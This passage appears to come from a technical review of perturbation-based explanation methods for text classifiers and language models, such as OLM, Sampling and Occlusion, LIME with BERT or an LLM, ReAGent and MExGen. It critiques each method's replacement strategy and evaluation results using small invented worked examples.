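- the odds of "great" against "total" before "fun", divided by the same odds before "mess"
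- the odds of "fun" against "mess" after "great", divided by the same odds after "total".

BERT computes these four sets of odds in four separate runs, so the two ratios can differ. If they do, no collection of texts could have produced all four sets. The scores of the two words are then based on slightly different assumptions about what people write, even though a coloured display presents them as parts of one explanation. For a single word, this inconsistency adds no error beyond the ordinary errors in BERT's probabilities. How much it changes the ranking of words in real texts is an open question.

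Switching to a newer masked model such as ModernBERT would replace all of these probabilities, and the effect on the scores is hard to predict from the model's accuracy alone. For OLM, we can find the words whose scores could change without running the classifier. We run both masked models once for each gap and compare the probabilities they assign to each replacement. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the two exact OLM scores must be close too. Otherwise, we have to run the classifier on the replacements whose probabilities differ to find out whether the choice of masked model matters.

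## Replacing several words at once and explaining generated text

Classifiers lose only a few points of accuracy when a single word is missing, so realistic replacements should matter more for methods that remove many words at once. The problem of how to replace removed words also arises when explaining language models that generate text, which may take a long prompt as input and produce a whole answer instead of a label.

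### Resampling the words around a phrase

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, used a language model to replace words before IM and OLM appeared, but they replaced the words around a phrase and blanked the phrase itself. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, addresses a problem with phrases such as "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes a review with this phrase less negative, so leave-one-out treats the word as evidence against the label "positive", although it usually expresses praise. Jin and colleagues want a score for "interesting" that does not depend on the "not" before it.

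The method has four steps:

1. Keep the phrase and hide the nearest words on either side of it.
2. Draw new words for the hidden positions from a language model, given the phrase and the rest of the text.
3. Run the classifier on the new text twice, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
4. Subtract the second output from the first, and average this difference over the draws.

As a formula,

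score of the phrase = average over c of [ s(c with the phrase) − s(c with padding) ],

where c is the text with its new neighbouring words and s is the classifier's raw score for a label, before it becomes a probability. These invented values show the effect on "interesting":

| Word before "interesting" | Draws | Score with "interesting" | Score with padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (the original) | 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
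| very | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| quite | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Leave-one-out uses only the first row and gives "interesting" a score of −2. Sampling and Occlusion averages over all ten draws and gives it 2.5. The same steps give a score for "not" and for the whole phrase "not interesting". Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score shows how much the combination adds.

Jin and colleagues generate the replacements with an older type of language model trained on the classifier's own training data, so the replacements resemble film reviews more than BERT's general English does. A masked language model could also supply them. Jin and colleagues report that their method scored phrases better than earlier methods, on automatic measures and in human evaluation.

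The padding is open to the same objection as placeholder tokens, but unlike BERT's predictions, it never replaces a phrase with itself, so a predictable phrase can still get a high score. The two runs in each comparison also use the same neighbouring words. If a classifier ignores both the phrase and the padding, the phrase therefore scores exactly zero, even though the phrase influenced which neighbours the language model proposed.

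The score describes the phrase across many possible contexts, so it is less suitable for explaining one text. If the classifier labels a review containing "not interesting" as negative, a reader needs the score of the whole phrase to understand why, because "interesting" alone can have a positive score.

### LIME with BERT in the gaps

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for many copies of a text, each with some words removed, and scores each word by its coefficient in that model.

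Pham and colleagues found that accuracy on these thinned copies, with about half of the words missing, fell by 16.38 points on SST, 25.74 on e-SNLI and 17.85 on MultiRC. These losses are several times those from removing a single word. Unnatural text does not account for all of the loss, because removing half of a review can also remove the words that determine its label. Pham and colleagues do not report the losses after BERT fills the gaps, so the figures don't show how much of the problem BERT repairs.

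Pham and colleagues' version of LIME makes 1,000 copies of a text with words removed, and BERT fills each gap with its most probable token, without averaging over alternatives. They argue that the full average would be too slow and that the top token already has a probability of at least 0.81. But that figure comes from texts with one missing word, and only from the cases where BERT predicted the original. With half of a text missing, BERT has much less context, so its top token should usually have a lower probability and represent the alternatives less well. Filling the gaps one at a time gave results similar to filling them all at once.

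Pham and colleagues tested the change by retraining classifiers on SST-2 without the highest-scoring words. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy in percent, where lower is better, with the earlier results for leave-one-out by deletion as a comparison:

| Words removed | Filler in the test | LIME | LIME with BERT | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.59 |
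| 20% | None | 75.30 | 72.22 | 68.94 |
| 30% | None | 77.45 | 70.82 | 67.89 |
| 10% | BERT | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.79 |
| 20% | BERT | 73.44 | 70.44 | 71.95 |
| 30% | BERT | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.62 |

LIME with BERT did better than plain LIME in all six comparisons, and in three more that used a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 to replace the words deleted in the test. This consistency is good evidence that BERT improves LIME on this measure, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The largest difference is 6.63 points, when the test deletes 30% of the words, but it shrinks to 0.09 points when BERT replaces the deleted words. Plain LIME's accuracy rises from 75.30 to 77.45 as the test deletes more words, possibly because the deletions revealed the label, and this rise accounts for part of the 6.63-point difference.

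Leave-one-out, which needs neither BERT nor 1,000 copies, did better than LIME with BERT in three of the six comparisons, including both at 30%. So replacing words reduced a weakness of LIME but did not make it clearly better than leave-one-out, the simplest method.

Agreement with human highlights did not improve. On SST, F1 fell from 0.5677 to 0.5573 because a loss of precision outweighed a small gain in recall. Both values are close to 0.54, the F1 from highlighting every token, so the difference provides little evidence that either method is better. Filling LIME's gaps with the BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 gave an F1 of 0.5566. This was a weak test of whether better replacements help, because fine-tuning had only reduced BERT's average penalty for missing words in SST-2 from 3.50 to 3.29.

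### Credit for words that the classifier ignores

IM and OLM always give a score of zero to a word that the classifier ignores, but this isn't guaranteed when BERT fills several gaps at once. In LIME with BERT, such a word can get a nonzero score because it affects BERT's predictions for other words in the text.

Take the e-SNLI pair about hot air balloons, and suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 if the first sentence contains "balloons" and 0.1 if it does not. The classifier ignores "hot". To keep the example small, we remove "hot", "balloons", both or neither, and always keep "air". BERT's replacements here are invented:

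| "hot" | "balloons" | Phrase after BERT fills the gaps | Output with BERT | Output with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | hot air balloons | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removed | Kept | the air balloons | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kept | Removed | hot air balloons | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Removed | Removed | the air crew | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four texts have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average output when the word is kept minus the average when it is removed. With deletion, "hot" scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and "balloons" scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With BERT, both words score 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

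"Hot" gets half the credit because BERT restores "balloons" when "hot" remains. The classifier responds only to "balloons" in all four texts, so the score for "hot" reflects word associations that BERT learned from English. Conditional Shapley values have the same error when they credit an input that a model does not use. A better masked model would not correct it, because "hot air" makes "balloons" likely in English.

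In LIME with BERT, removing another word from a copy of the text that already has words missing can also change BERT's replacements for the other missing words. Sampling and Occlusion avoids this problem by keeping the neighbouring words the same while it removes a phrase.

Pham and colleagues do not measure how often ignored words get credit this way. Scores on their retraining test might even improve when this happens, because a word that helps BERT predict an important word often carries some of the same information about the label. The better retraining results therefore do not show that LIME with BERT is more accurate at identifying the evidence the classifier uses.

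### Altered texts from a large language model

A large language model can fill several gaps with a coherent phrase, which is difficult for BERT. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the altered texts for LIME. For each original text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 20 masks, each of which specifies the words to keep and the words to replace. The choice favours words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words.
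2. For ten of the masks, instruct Claude to fill the gaps so that the original label still fits.
3. For the other ten, instruct it to fill the gaps so that a different label fits, without using synonyms of the important words.
4. Run the classifier on the 20 new texts and fit a linear model, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

Claude has to keep the unmasked words exactly as they are and write one text for each mask. This is the main difference from LLiMe, a 2025 method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so the linear model cannot separate their effects on the classifier.

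Mihaila and colleagues tested the method with BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets. They used SST-2, unacceptable sentences from CoLA, and hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts with human highlights. They included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen word without a highlight. Random scores would give 0.5:

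| | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest value on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report gains of 34% to 135% over LIME. But the largest gains are over LIME values well below chance. On CoLA, LIME's value is 0.255, so reversing its ranking would give 0.745, which is higher than any result in the table. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to its nonsensical texts, but noisy outputs alone should bring the value closer to 0.5. Something more systematic probably contributed, such as words that people highlight getting negative scores when LIME deletes them. The comparison with integrated gradients, which LIME-LLM beats by 0.016 to 0.058, is more informative.

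On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top-ranked words, integrated gradients scored higher than LIME-LLM on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly higher on HateXplain. LIME-LLM led only on CoLA.

The evaluation and the method also rely on related language models. The main text describes the SST-2 and CoLA highlights as human annotations, but an appendix explains that a language model generated them and two people verified them. Mihaila and colleagues compared several models for this task and selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same family as the one that alters the texts. They also used highlights from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refine the instructions for altering SST-2 and CoLA texts. Related models may select similar words as important, which would raise the agreement between explanations and highlights regardless of what the classifier does. The method's lead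 over integrated gradients on HateXplain, 0.627 to 0.579, is better evidence because people wrote that dataset's highlights. All three comparisons still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Claude's judgments can directly affect the scores because the instructions name a label. The linear model receives the masked words but not which instruction Claude followed. Suppose a classifier gives the original label a probability of 0.9 for all ten texts that should keep it and 0.1 for all ten that should change it. The word "film" does not affect its output, but is masked in eight of the texts with a changed label and only two of the others. The average probability is then 0.74 when "film" is kept and 0.26 when it is masked. The linear model may attribute some of this difference to other words, but it can still attribute some to "film", even though the difference comes from changes Claude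 made elsewhere.

Twenty texts are also very few for fitting a linear model. An average SST-2 text has about 20 tokens, so the model has about as many coefficients as there are texts to fit. The classifier's outputs therefore determine the coefficients poorly, and the coefficients depend heavily on the fitting procedure's penalty for large values.

LIME-LLM's results varied considerably with the language model when the classifier stayed the same. On SST-2, its ROC-AUC was 0.681 with Claude, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. On HateXplain, the values were 0.626, 0.659 and 0.550, respectively. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM scored lower than integrated gradients on both datasets.

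The method sends the language model one request per text. The 150 explanations took about 58 minutes with Claude, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours.

### Replacing parts of a prompt

A generative language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, it uses the context (the prompt and the answer so far) to compute a probability for every possible next token. An attribution can therefore measure how much each context token affects the probability of the next token.

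*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) explains generated text by replacing some of the context tokens with RoBERTa's predictions, running the generative model again, and recording how much the probability of the next token changes. It repeats this many times with different tokens replaced to build up a score for every context token. The method needs no extra training and no access to the generative model's inner workings.

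Zhao and Shan report that, on six models from two families, the scores were consistently more faithful than those of other common methods. They measured faithfulness with soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. These metrics do not use RoBERTa's replacements, so they avoid the most direct form of the bias in IM's original evaluation.

They also tried random tokens and tokens of the same part of speech as replacements. Neither gave consistently more faithful scores than RoBERTa, and both needed more steps for the scores to settle. In this experiment, the clearest benefit of plausible replacements was speed. With RoBERTa, the average number of steps ranged from 108 to 364, depending on the model. The standard deviation was larger than the average for five of the six models, so some explanations needed far more steps than average. Explaining every token of a long answer would multiply the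 number of steps by the number of tokens.

*ReAGent* shares two problems with the methods for classifiers. RoBERTa can restore the original token, and a token that the generative model does not use can seem important because it influences RoBERTa's predictions for other removed tokens.

### Averaging a prompt token out with the same model

Shilpika and colleagues, who use the generative model itself to weight the replacements, keep one response r fixed and define the score of the token at position i in the prompt p as

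Aᵢ = log₂ [ P(r | p) / P(r | p₋ᵢ) ],

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt with an unknown token at position i. With base 2, a score of 1 bit means that knowing the token doubles the probability of the response.

The model can compute the numerator directly. It gives each token of the response a probability based on all the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. The denominator is harder to compute, because the model works from left to right and cannot read a prompt with a gap. Shilpika and colleagues therefore put every vocabulary token w in the gap:

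P(r | p₋ᵢ) = Σ P(w | p₋ᵢ) · P(r | p₋ᵢ, w).

This is the average from IM and OLM, with the probability of a response in place of the probability of a label. The weight P(w | p₋ᵢ) has to reflect the words on both sides of the gap. Bayes' rule provides it:

P(w | p₋ᵢ) = P(w | before) · P(after | before, w) / Σ P(v | before) · P(after | before, v),

where "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap, and the sum runs over all tokens v. The model can compute every factor on the right from its next-token probabilities.

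As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the response is "France". We consider only two tokens for the first position:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of "is the capital of" after it | Product | Weight | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| London | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

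The weights are the products divided by their total. When the first token is unknown, the probability of "France" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.386. The score of "Paris" is log₂(0.95 / 0.386), or 1.30 bits.

Applying Bayes' rule once more turns the definition around:

Aᵢ = log₂ [ P(pᵢ | p₋ᵢ, r) / P(pᵢ | p₋ᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the original token. The score therefore also measures how much the response raises the probability of the token. In the example, the response "France" raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.4 to 0.984, which again gives 1.30 bits.

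This second form shows that a token cannot score more than −log₂ P(pᵢ | p₋ᵢ), because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the model gives the original token a probability of 0.98 from the rest of the prompt, the limit is 0.03 bits, however much the response would change with another token. IM's limit rises when a classifier is nearly certain of its label, but this one depends only on how predictable the token is. So using the same model for the replacements and the response does not solve the problem of predictable words.

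The experiments cover seven prompts and eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Shilpika and colleagues also calculated how widely each model spread its probability over the vocabulary at each prompt position. Tokens with scores near zero were mostly at positions where a few tokens had nearly all the probability. The limit on predictable tokens produces part of this pattern by itself. The older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, were exceptions to the pattern, which Shilpika and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models had learned the distribution of their training texts less well.

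Negative scores can help improve a prompt. In one test, the prompt gave a short passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. A small Llama model gave a garbled answer that contained the right year, 1997. Its tokenizer had split the heading "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score, which means that replacing it with other tokens would on average have made this answer more likely. One such token was "entence", which completes the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a clearer answer. Changing only the second token, which produced the nonsense word "Passentence", had the same effect. The heading therefore affected the answer, but a single example does not show how reliably the scores find such problems.

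#### Cost and comparison with other methods

The published method sums over the whole vocabulary, so it needs one model run for every vocabulary token at every prompt position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 40 tokens, it needs two million runs. Shilpika and colleagues used a supercomputer's A100 graphics processors, and they suggest limiting the sum to the most probable tokens in future work. Small rounding differences on graphics processors can change the probabilities from one run to the next, so they used slower settings that prevent this.

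Apart from rounding, the calculation is exact for the model's own distribution, but this distribution only approximates the prompts that people might write. In a prompt about a police officer, for example, the Llama model gave "customs" and "security" much higher probabilities than "police". Several of the models were also trained to follow instructions. This training is meant to improve their answers and may make their predictions of users' prompts less accurate.

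Shilpika and colleagues compared their scores with those from occlusion, LIME, *ReAGent* and two gradient-based methods on six of the models. They report that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases on four measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The comparison used seven prompts, which are too few to establish a general ranking. *ReAGent* did not run on the Llama model in their software. The deletion test replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour methods that also use replacements.

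#### When the explainer is also the model being explained

Using one model for both parts of the average removes the mismatch between two tokenizers and two sets of training data, and keeps an outside model's errors out of the score. But the score still depends on the replacement probabilities, which now change whenever the model changes. Two models could respond identically to every prompt and still give "Paris" different scores, because one assigns "Paris" a higher probability within the prompt. With IM or OLM and a fixed BERT, two classifiers with identical outputs always get identical scores.

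This makes comparisons between generative models harder to interpret. A token may score higher for one model because that model's response depends more on it, or because the model assigns it a lower probability given the rest of the prompt. Reporting P(pᵢ | p₋ᵢ), which the method already computes, beside each score would help separate these explanations.

### Dropping whole sentences

Other tools for generative models drop text without replacing it. One is MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues developed for tasks such as summarizing articles and answering questions about a document (*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, 2025). It first scores large units, such as sentences, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those.

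In one example, a model is given a document that says Beyoncé was "born and raised in Houston" and is asked where she was born. With the full document, it answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, it answers that the information is not in the context. MExGen measures this change by either the drop in the probability of the original answer or the difference in wording between the two answers. The second measure also works for models that return only text.

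MExGen can use leave-one-out or a version of LIME that drops only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered documents closer to the original than standard LIME does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that five to ten altered documents per unit can give good results. At that rate, a 20-word review would need 100 to 200 altered texts if each word were a unit, compared with 20 in LIME-LLM.

Leave-one-out came close to the more elaborate methods in the MExGen tests. These tests removed the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens from news articles and measured the effect on a summarization model. Leave-one-out scored 13.1, the modified LIME 13.6 and a version of SHAP for long texts 9.4, where higher is better. The tests remove units the same way MExGen's explanations do, so they cannot show whether replacing the text would have been better.

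Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried using BERT to replace single removed words. They found no measurable benefit over a fixed filler such as an empty string, and noted that this agreed with Pham and colleagues' mixed results, but they give no figures. BERT would be a less obvious choice for whole sentences, because it predicts one token per gap and an article with one sentence missing is usually still natural text.
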